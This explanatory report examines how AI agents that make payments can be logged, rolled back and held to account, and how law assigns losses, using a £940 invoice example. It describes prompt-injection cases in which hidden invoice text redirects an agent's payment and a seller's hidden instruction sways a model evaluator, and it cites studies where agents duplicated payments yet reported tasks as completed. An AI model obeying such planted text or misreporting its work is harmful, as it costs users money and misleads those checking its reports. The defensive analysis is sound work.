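NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about identity for agents, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The bank's log could then show that the firm's purchasing agent sent the £940 under the manager's authority. This is much easier inside a company than in a public shop, which has little control over how customers' agents identify themselves. The post also warns that people will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

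### Enough detail to explain a decision

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not explain them. An entry that reads "invoice approved, £940 sent" shows the outcome, but if the payment was wrong, the firm also needs to know what the agent saw. The supplier record may have contained an old account number, or a tool may have returned the wrong purchase order.

Han argues that logging a verdict isn't the same as logging the process that led to it. In lending, reconstructing a decision takes the applicant's data, the exact version of the lender's policy, and the replies from outside services as they stood at the time. The equivalent for the paper invoice would be:

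- the manager's instruction and any limits on it
- the invoice, purchase order and delivery note as the agent received them
- the supplier record and payment policy at that moment
- the version of the model and its instructions
- every request the agent sent and every reply it received

The firm can't rely on rerunning the agent instead of saving this material. Han found that fixing the version of a model hosted by an outside company doesn't preserve everything else the model runs on. A later test could therefore give a different answer even if the firm had changed nothing. Getting the same answer wouldn't prove much either, because the agent might have reached it differently.

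How much to keep should depend on what the agent may do. Han defines a "Verifiability Gap", which is in effect

gap = max(0, evidence required − evidence kept)

If a firm lets an agent make payments it used to only suggest, but keeps the same sparse log, a gap opens between what the log records and what the firm needs to explain a payment, even though the agent's work hasn't changed. The gap can also widen over time, because the supplier may have replaced the model before an auditor asks about a decision.

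### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress would require some agents to keep records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the bill as pending there and expected it to change in committee.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, and the Federal Trade Commission would register the companies that provide these agents. In return, the agents would have to follow their users' instructions and keep real-time, auditable records. NIST would identify or develop technical standards for these records and for proving that a user had authorized an agent.

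A discussion draft that U.S. Senator Warner released in June would require an agent to give users its records on request, except for any that the user has told it to delete. The exception would protect privacy, but it would also let a user delete an instruction to buy and then deny having given it.

The bill would help with only part of the shirt dispute. It puts the duty to keep records on the agent's side, so the user could obtain the agent provider's account of the task. But as Luitel points out, it wouldn't expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence from the user's request through the shop and the payment firm.

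It also assumes that agents will reach platforms through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The actions of these agents, which include Meta's Muse, are the hardest to identify afterwards.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has started with agents inside organisations. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, the NCCoE asks how agents can log "their actions and intent" so that others can verify the log and nobody can tamper with it, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation.

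The systems that an agent acts on can record its actions, but an agent's log of its own intent is another self-report. The user's intent is easier to establish if somebody saves the instruction before the agent starts. Kotz, describing comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, calls for durable logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and other inputs came from. After a bad payment, the log could show that a new account number came from the supplier's email and not from the firm's own records, so an investigator would know where to look first.

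The project doesn't yet cover the shirt dispute. The initial work covers organisations that can control and observe their own agents, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues say later work might cover public-facing agents and agents that individuals use. The firm could apply the first results to its purchasing agent, but couldn't use them to judge how far to trust the supplier's agent.

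The project has drawn a lot of interest but is still at an early stage. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. At that point the NCCoE's demonstration was still planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, and the NCCoE invites further feedback as new material appears. NIST also published a second blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

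### The cost of keeping everything

A small firm can store complete records cheaply. Suppose each payment takes 20 calls to the model, and each call involves 40 kilobytes of text. Saving all the text takes 800 kilobytes per payment, or about 117 gigabytes a year at 400 payments a day. At two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year of records would cost less than $3 a month.

A large payment network handling 10,000 payments a second would need about 250 petabytes a year to store full records. Short entries of two kilobytes each, containing the task reference, the rule, the decision and a hash, would reduce this to about 630 terabytes. It therefore makes sense for the agent provider to keep the full record and for the shop and payment firm to keep short entries that point to it.

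This division is also better for privacy. The full record of a purchase may include a user's health problems, a family argument or other people's emails, none of which a shop needs to see. Luitel notes that agents may also request prescriptions or submit benefits appeals, and a task reference would leave a trail through those services. Even a random reference lets companies connect a person's activities if it stays in use for long. Luitel would therefore make each reference short-lived and show it only to the companies involved in that task.

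Detailed logs can also help thieves. NIST warns that people often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where anyone who reads the logs may be able to use them. The logging software should remove these secrets before it writes an entry, because removing them later would break the chain of hashes.

The same problem arises when a user asks a company to delete personal information. One solution is to build the chain from a fingerprint of each entry instead of the entry itself:

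*d*(*i*) = *H*(entry *i*, *r*(*i*))

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *d*(*i*))

where *r*(*i*) is a long random number. The provider can delete the entry and its random number but keep *d*(*i*), and the rest of the chain will still match. Without the random number, nobody can recover the deleted text by hashing likely guesses.

Deletion still destroys evidence. If the user in the shirt dispute had deleted the approved limits, the log would show that an entry once existed but not that it prohibited buying. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the instruction, the limits and the final order until the deadline for disputing the charge passes, and delete the rest of the conversation much sooner.

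## Can a wrong transaction be halted midway or undone?

A good record can show that a payment was wrong, but it doesn't bring the money back. Atomicity prevents half-finished payments within one bank, but many of an agent's tasks involve several companies. Suppose the manager asks the agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair. The agent buys a £300 non-refundable flight and then tries to book a hotel, but the last room has gone. The firm has now paid for the flight, and the manager has nowhere to stay.

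No database can treat the flight and the hotel as one atomic transaction. The airline and the hotel run separate systems, and neither will keep its records locked while an agent spends 20 minutes comparing options. The flight is also nonrefundable, whatever happens to the rest of the trip.

### Sagas and partial compensation

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as a way to handle long tasks. A saga divides the task into small transactions, each of which takes effect on its own, and pairs each one with a compensating transaction that reverses it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the sequence as

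*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, *C*<sub>*n*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

where *C*<sub>1</sub> compensates for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If step *j* fails, the system compensates for the steps before it, starting with the most recent. On the manager's trip, *T*<sub>1</sub> buys the flight and *T*<sub>2</sub> books the hotel. When *T*<sub>2</sub> fails, *C*<sub>1</sub> cancels the flight.

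Cancelling this flight returns none of the fare, so the saga completes correctly but the firm still loses £300. Compensation is often partial. In Chang and Geng's travel example, the compensating step for a flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees".

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes compensation from exact restoration, which is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A payment to a supplier fails the last condition as soon as the money arrives. A refund is therefore only compensation, and even a full refund can leave costs, such as a week without the money or a sale the supplier turned down.

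Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how far a mistake with each could be undone. Their draft labels put 333 tools in the most reversible class and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. A firm that relies on such labels should expect some to overstate how easily a mistake can be undone.

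The cheapest remedy is often to change the order of the steps. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agent can book the room first and then buy the flight. If the second booking fails on one trip in ten, buying the flight first costs the firm an average of £30 per trip, while booking the hotel first costs nothing.

Putting the irreversible step last works only when there is one such step. If the only room left is also non-refundable, the agent has to commit to one purchase before it knows whether the other will succeed. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, explain that no software on the agent's side can remove this risk, because the companies have to take part. For example, the airline and the hotel could each hold a place for ten minutes and promise to honour it. The agent would confirm both once it had two holds, or let one lapse if it couldn't get the other. Many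 online services don't offer such holds.

### Undo systems for language-model agents

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let a language model act first and have the user check the result, with an undo function and limits on the damage. Few systems have followed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

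SagaLLM applies sagas to teams of agents. It plans the steps and their compensating actions in advance, and keeps important facts outside the model's working memory. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as organising a family dinner after a relative's flight is delayed. Without SagaLLM, Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, although the instructions required someone to stay at home. The test is reasonable evidence for storing constraints outside the model, but it involved no payments or real bookings.

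In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software that logs every action to handle recovery. After a failure, the software retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. It still uses a language model for some tasks, such as finding a compensating action when nobody has specified one.

In their hardest test, Perera and colleagues asked an agent to book flights for three people and rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. On GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. But the results suggest that a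 better model won't necessarily make rollback reliable.

Compensation can also be excessive. In another test, which had no solution, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's usual limits. The system replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. With real bookings, many of these could have incurred a cancellation fee.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, by default it treats the tool as having had no lasting effect. This is dangerous, and it is wrong for the non-refundable flight. A payment system should instead stop and tell the manager if it can't find a compensating action.

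### Holding back the irreversible step

Atomix avoids some of these problems by holding irreversible actions, such as emails or transfers, until the rest of the task is ready to complete. It makes refundable reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly makes reversible changes on a separate copy of the data and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks.

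Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with tasks that included an irreversible message and then failed or were abandoned. The message should never have gone out. The table shows how often it did in 500 trials with each method.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
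| Atomix, with the message labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its score by blocking everything. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on correct labels, which Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests are hard to get right.

Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a set of retail tasks, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly. Most of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, but restarting from a checkpoint reached 53%, and its difference from Atomix was not statistically significant.

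For the trade fair, this kind of software would hold the flight purchase until the hotel had confirmed a room. In the meantime, the fare may rise or someone else may buy the seat. Like a spending limit in the software around the agent, this software covers only the actions that pass through it.

### Paying twice after a timeout

Some payments need undoing only because the agent made them twice. Suppose the agent tells the bank to pay the paper supplier £940, and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the request never reached the bank or the bank paid and its reply was lost.

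*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an action succeeds but the reply is lost. Agents that simply tried again duplicated 35% of wire transfers and 60% of subscription renewals. The agents ran on two small Llama models, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger test, with nine recent models and 25,930 simulated tasks. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action 0.5% of the time, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before trying again. But when the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated 56% of actions.

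Checking fails in the second case because the bank has not yet processed the first request. The agent sends £940 at 10:00:00 and gets no reply. At 10:00:40 it checks the account, finds no payment, and sends the money again. At 10:01:30 the bank processes the delayed first request, and the supplier has £1,880. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until the first request arrives, the agent cannot tell whether it is delayed or lost.

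Waiting before checking helps only if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of tasks.

Li also found that a misleading check can be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of unprotected actions that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't look up. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. When agents duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so the user would have had little reason to look for a duplicate.

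The software around the model can cause duplicates too. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the error reaches the model. In Li's tests, these automatic retries cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Why the request key must come from the task

The solution is the unique reference that banks already use to recognise a repeated payment, which software engineers call an idempotency key. If the first request is delayed and arrives after the retry, it carries the same key, so the recipient recognises it as a repeat and does not process it again.

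In Li's simulation, offering keys for every action that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, with no other change. The agents used the keys in 98% of the tasks where something went wrong. Keys also help when the network delivers one request twice, which gives the agent no error to react to. Without keys, this fault produced duplicates 74% of the time.

But keys work only if the receiving service supports them. In Sah and colleagues' tests, keys eliminated duplicate transfers and renewals, but only three of the 12 services recognised them. Across all 12, the share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%.

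A key also has to stay the same when the agent tries again, which is harder with a language model than with a conventional program. One common method calculates the key from the request itself. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

key = *H*(agent, type of action, content of the request, time period)

where *H* is a hash function. This is safe while the software resends a saved request under its original key. But suppose the agent crashes and starts the task again. Its first payment had the note "Paper, invoice 1182", and its second has "Invoice 1182 for paper". The hash changes, and the bank sees two different payments. The key would also change if the second attempt fell in a new time period.

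Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that agents restored from a saved checkpoint wrote slightly different requests. Servers treated these as new, so duplicate payments were possible.

A key based on the task avoids the problem:

key = *H*(firm, supplier, invoice number, "pay")

Invoice 1182 from this supplier has the same key however the agent words the payment. Next month's invoice has a different key, even if it is also for £940. A key calculated only from the amount and the payee would wrongly block that second payment.

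The software should create the key and save it before the first attempt, so that the model can't change it. In two of Li's cases, an agent made up a new key when it retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both cases produced duplicates. None of the 432 retries that kept the original key produced a duplicate. The software should also save the exact request, because some services, including Stripe, reject a reused key if the request details have changed, instead of returning the original result.

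### Escrow and proof of delivery

Keys prevent an accidental second payment, but they can't help if the firm pays once and the paper never arrives. Zhang and colleagues list this gap between payment and service among the main problems of agent payments on blockchains. With Coinbase's x402 protocol, for example, software pays for individual web requests before the seller provides anything.

Escrow closes the gap by holding the money until the seller delivers. In *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), the process for the paper order would be:

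1. The firm approves the terms, including what will count as proof of delivery.
2. The £940 goes into escrow, where neither the firm's agent nor the supplier can spend it.
3. The supplier delivers the paper, and the system collects evidence, such as a verifiable copy of the courier's web page.
4. A verifier compares the evidence with the terms.
5. If they match, the escrow releases the £940 to the supplier.

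TessPay is a design, which Goenka and colleagues support with a threat analysis and example uses. It gives the firm time to stop a bad payment, but only if the terms cover the problem. If the agent ordered toner by mistake and the terms require only delivery, the escrow will still pay once the toner arrives.

ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, provides a common structure for such deals. Mao and colleagues describe its three roles as client, provider and evaluator. A job starts as "open" and becomes "funded" when the client deposits the money. It becomes "submitted" when the provider hands in the work, and then reaches a final state. The standard's designers pointed to more than $3 million in payments made without escrow or verification between agents on one platform, although nobody has audited that figure.

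The hard part is deciding whether the supplier has met the terms. A courier's receipt can show that 40 boxes arrived, but someone has to judge the quality of a market report or a piece of software. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) warn against leaving that judgement to one language model. Such models tend to rate longer answers and their own output more highly, and a cleverly written submission can manipulate them.

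The proposed RAILS protocol combines several kinds of checker and ranks the evidence they use. The firm might accept a courier's signed receipt but not the supplier's own word. A decision stays provisional until the evidence is strong enough, the checkers have resolved any disagreement, and the time for appeals has passed. The protocol's central guarantee is that no significant payment rests on evidence below the agreed standard. The evidence can still be false, since a courier can sign a false receipt.

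### What would it cost to bribe the evaluator?

The evaluator releases the money, so it is an obvious target for a dishonest seller, who doesn't have to corrupt anyone else. Mao and colleagues call the evaluator a new point of attack. One defence is to make it deposit a bond, which it loses if it is caught cheating.

Suppose the evaluator gains *G* from a false approval and gets caught with probability *p*. If it keeps the gain either way, a bond *B* makes cheating unprofitable on average when

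*p* × *B* > *G*, or *B* > *G* / *p*

If an evaluator is offered a £500 bribe and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the bond must exceed £2,500. The threshold would fall to £2,000 if the evaluator also had to give up the bribe when caught. If the evaluator kept the bribe and only one false approval in 20 was discovered, the threshold would rise to £10,000.

The firm won't know how large a bribe the supplier might offer, but it can work out an upper limit. A supplier that hasn't delivered gains at most £940 from a false approval, so it has no reason to offer more. At the same rate of discovery, a bond above £4,700 would therefore deter any bribe for this one order.

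This protection weakens if the same bond covers many orders. With ten £940 orders in progress, the evaluator could take up to £9,400 in bribes to falsely approve them all. Even if each false approval had an independent one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss from a £4,700 bond would be only about £4,200. The bond has to grow with the total value of the orders the evaluator is handling.

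The calculation also assumes that others can tell when the evaluator has cheated. RAILS cites earlier designs in which challengers deposit their own money to dispute a decision, and evaluators who approved bad work lose theirs. This works well for a computation that anyone can repeat, but less well for a market report, where a generous evaluator and a bribed one may look the same.

A bond deters only those who would lose it. If a seller hides an instruction in its work and the evaluator's model follows it, the evaluator's owner loses the bond while the seller keeps the £940. So ordinary software, rather than a model, should make the decision wherever a signed receipt or a count of boxes is enough.

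### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

If the money has already gone, the chance of recovering it depends partly on how the agent paid. The table compares the usual arrangements, though details vary by country and provider.

| Method | Before the payment completes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The seller can cancel an approved charge before collecting it | The seller can refund the charge, or the card issuer can reverse it through a chargeback |
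| Bank transfer | The payer can usually cancel a scheduled transfer, but an instant one leaves within seconds | The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but often needs the recipient to agree |
| Stablecoin | The payer has very little time to stop the transfer | The recipient can send the money back; some issuers can freeze it |

Card payments are the easiest to reverse because the card network has rules for taking money back from a seller even if the seller objects. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan note that a chargeback can follow even a validly authorised payment. With a bank transfer, speed matters most, because a thief who receives £940 in seconds can move it on before the firm's bookkeeper opens the next bank statement.

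A direct stablecoin payment is complete once the blockchain includes the transaction, according to Zhang and colleagues. There is no intermediary bank to reverse it. The company that issues the stablecoin may be able to freeze the recipient's balance, but this doesn't return the money to the firm that paid. Escrow can make a stablecoin payment reversible, but only until the escrow releases the money.

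Sellers have good reason to prefer payments that customers can't reverse. A dishonest customer can receive the paper and then dispute the card charge, and an agent could file many such disputes. A supplier may therefore offer a discount for an instant transfer. The firm can safely accept the discount from a supplier it has used for years, since that supplier will probably return an overpayment. A card or escrow is usually worth the extra cost when the agent found the supplier only that morning.

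Reversing a payment is also different from reversing a purchase. If the firm paid for the £300 flight by card, a chargeback would probably fail, because the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered, on the terms the agent accepted.

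## Who bears the loss when an authorised agent pays the wrong party?

When nobody can get the money back from the recipient, the loss falls on the user, a bank, the seller or the company that supplied the agent. Under payment law, who bears it depends mostly on whether the payer authorised the payment, which is harder to establish when an agent made it.

Arzu Abbasova describes a hypothetical test case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026. A microbusiness lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved the payment individually. The case closely resembles that of the firm and its £940 paper invoice.

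If the fraudster was posing as a real supplier, the firm has lost £940 and may still owe the supplier £940 for the paper, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt.

### Did the firm consent?

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, in a form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer usually bears no more than £35 of the loss. Large companies can agree to weaker protection, but microbusinesses can't.

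These rules are open to interpretation in the case of the redirected invoice. The bank can argue that the firm knowingly gave its agent the power to settle invoices under £1,000, and that the agent settled one. The firm can reply that it never agreed to payments directed by a fraudster's hidden text. Abbasova distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and a wider discretion to choose recipients. The rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent.

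The firm's argument is strongest if it agreed with the bank that the agent could pay only three saved accounts. If that restriction appears only in the agent's instructions, the bank never agreed to it and can say it received consent in the usual form.

The burden of proof helps the firm somewhat, because when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment properly. Even then, a record that somebody used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation.

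But the firm could still bear the loss even if it shows that it did not consent to the payment. A customer who breaks the account's security terms intentionally or through gross negligence can be liable for the whole of an unauthorised payment. Sharing a bank password with an agent often breaches those terms, and a bank could rely on that breach to hold the firm liable. A firm that connected its agent through a channel the bank had approved would be much safer.

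### Was anybody deceived?

If the payment was authorised, the firm can claim under the UK's reimbursement rules for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. These rules took effect in October 2024 and cover consumers, charities and microbusinesses. The bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so the firm would get back at least £840. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally.

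Under the definition of an APP scam, the fraudster has to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending the money, and "consumer" here includes microbusinesses. But in Abbasova's case the fraudster manipulated software, and the rules don't specify whether that counts.

The firm can reasonably reply that a business can only be deceived through whoever acts for it. If a clerk had believed the false invoice, few people would doubt that the fraudster had deceived the business. Similarly, in English criminal law, a person can commit fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 by submitting a false statement to a machine, even if no human reads it. This makes it easier to convict the fraudster, but it doesn't oblige a bank to reimburse anyone.

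Both sets of rules may therefore fail to cover the payment. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised if the firm asks for an ordinary refund, and that the fraudster did not deceive a customer if the firm claims for APP fraud. Abbasova calls this a "regulatory grey area".

Common law probably won't fill the gap. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. The court recognised an exception where the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is defrauding the customer. That exception developed from cases about dishonest people, such as company directors, and a £940 payment would give the bank little reason to suspect fraud.

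A short amendment could close the gap by extending the definition of an APP scam to software that acts for a customer. The Treasury is already consulting on the wider rules, including those for agent payments, and its proposals would move many detailed requirements into the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. KPMG's *Bringing customers with you* notes that the FCA published the Mills Review, its long-term study of AI in retail finance, in July. Neither the consultation nor the review changes what the firm can claim today.

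### The same invoice in the United States

An American microbusiness would probably bear the loss. Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic payments, protects only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted.

Under Article 4A, if a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment usually counts as the customer's own, even if no one authorised it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. That would be hard to prove here, because the firm's own agent sent the payment with the firm's credentials. The firm would have a much better case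 if it had already told the bank in writing to pay only certain accounts, because the bank must generally follow such a restriction.

Now suppose that a household's agent pays a $940 plumbing bill to a fraudster. Regulation E applies, and a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses no more than $50. To be unauthorised, the transfer must come from someone other than the consumer who has no actual authority to make it, and the consumer must receive no benefit. There are at least three ways to apply this definition:

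- The consumer made the transfer and the agent was only a tool. The bank owes nothing.
- The agent's provider made the transfer, using access that the consumer had given it. The regulation's official commentary makes consumers liable when someone they have given access exceeds their authority, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.
- The fraudster made the transfer by taking control of the agent. The fraudster had no authority, so the bank must refund the money.

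The third reading has some support, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the consumer's means of access by fraud. But the person impersonating the plumber never obtained the consumer's password and only misled the software that held it.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, says it is uncertain how existing law applies to agent payments. It also sees possible gaps in consumer lending law, but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. Its members would pay more refunds under the third reading, so they have an interest in the answer. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* takes the consumer side's view that existing protections apply to AI in full. Both could be right, since Regulation E can apply to the plumbing payment without making clear who made it.

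### What the rules on electronic agents settle

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, covers whether electronic agents can form a contract, rather than who bears the loss when one pays the wrong party. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each action. Two such agents can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it. If the firm's agent orders 40 boxes from the supplier's agent, the firm can't cancel the order just because no employee read it.

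The act also lets an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, provided that agent offered no chance to correct the mistake and the individual acts promptly and returns anything received. This rule suits a shopper who types 400 instead of 40 on a website, but it fits poorly when the shopper's own agent made the mistake.

The act leaves payment orders to Article 4A, so it can help establish that the firm owes its supplier for the paper, but it does not determine whether the bank must refund the money sent to the fraudster.

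American courts have already considered cases in which people paid redirected invoices. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false payment details to another dealer, which then sent the hacker more than $700,000 meant to pay for 20 vehicles. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial on whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care. If a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox, the supplier might therefore share the loss with the firm, but this would take a lawsuit costing far more than $940.

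### EU law and its unfinished reform

The British regulations are based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so a French or German microbusiness faces much the same question about consent. The EU has no equivalent of Britain's general reimbursement scheme for APP fraud, and the business would usually bear the loss if the payment was found to be authorised.

Name checks give European payers some protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer in euros. A bank that fails to do so may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account. Businesses may opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, but this would be a poor choice for a business whose agent releases hundreds of payments at once.

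A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but it doesn't apply yet. Parliament's summary of the deal included three changes to liability:

- A payment that a fraudster starts or alters will count as unauthorised.
- Banks will refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank.
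- Online platforms will have to compensate banks for refunds if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

The change on altered payments could help the microbusiness only if altering a payment includes changing an agent's plan before the agent instructs the bank. The provision on bank impersonation wouldn't help, because this fraudster posed as a supplier.

The EU has also extended its product liability rules to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim under these rules for injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so the rules wouldn't make an agent's provider refund the redirected payment.

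### Cards and chargebacks

Abbasova's fraudster took a bank transfer, so chargebacks can't help. Chargebacks matter when an agent buys from a shop by card. Card networks set the rules for them by contract, and these rules apply in addition to the law.

A chargeback needs a recognised reason. If the agent bought paper from a fake shop and nothing arrived, the firm could dispute the charge for non-delivery, whoever placed the order. If the agent ordered toner by mistake and the shop delivered it, the firm's case would be as weak as it was for the non-refundable flight. If hidden text led the agent to place an order nobody wanted, the firm might claim fraud, but the shop could reply that the firm had given the agent its card.

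American law generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, a limit that covers most small businesses' cards as well as consumers'. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Giving an agent the card could create apparent authority, even for a purchase that broke the agent's private instructions.

Merchants already bear much of the cost of fraud in remote card sales, although a stronger identity check at checkout can shift it to the bank that issued the card. IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* argues that merchants bear the risk of agent purchases by default, because card issuers can't verify the agent's identity or the customer's intent. IXOPAY sells payment technology to businesses, so it benefits if merchants worry about this risk.

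The networks have so far focused on recognising agents. Visa issues tokens that work only for a particular agent, and says this reduces fraud. EMVCo's draft framework (2026) covers how to show that a customer delegated a purchase. Better evidence of this kind could lead issuers to accept more of the risk. It could also make purchases influenced by an attacker harder for users to dispute, because the token would show that the user's own agent made them.

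The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, but it calls liability unresolved.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks wrote that consumers fear agents will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose money to fraud, and that they "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to approach when something goes wrong (*Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, Reuters story in The Express Tribune, 2026).

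In their report, the banks object to agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites, or that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. The report's five principles are transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*. The banks also warn that unclear responsibility could leave consumers unprotected and bring merchants a wave of chargebacks.

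The banks plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including telling the parties to a transaction when an agent is involved. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do and how the payment turned out, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record could help customers and shops, but it would be especially useful to a bank resisting a refund.

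Banks have other reasons to want a say in how agents pay. In June, Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI for payments by agents. Payment experts told Pizzolato (2026), in *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, that such moves put banks on the defensive. Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out* warns that agents threaten banks' and card issuers' profits from online shopping. The fraud risk is still real, but these commercial concerns help to explain why the banks' principles cover compatibility and choice as well as safety.

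Technology and payment companies are responding to the same worries mainly with products. Five days before the banks' report, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released tools to manage agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) noted that payment companies were already pressing ahead when the banks called for standards. Faster adoption brings these companies more transactions and more customers for their security tools, regardless of who pays for agents' mistakes.

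### Who should pay?

Each possible answer gives a different party a reason to improve its controls.

| Who pays | Controls this encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Stored supplier details, narrow permissions | A small firm can't inspect or repair the agent's model |
| The user's bank | Name checks, delays for new payees | The bank may block agents altogether |
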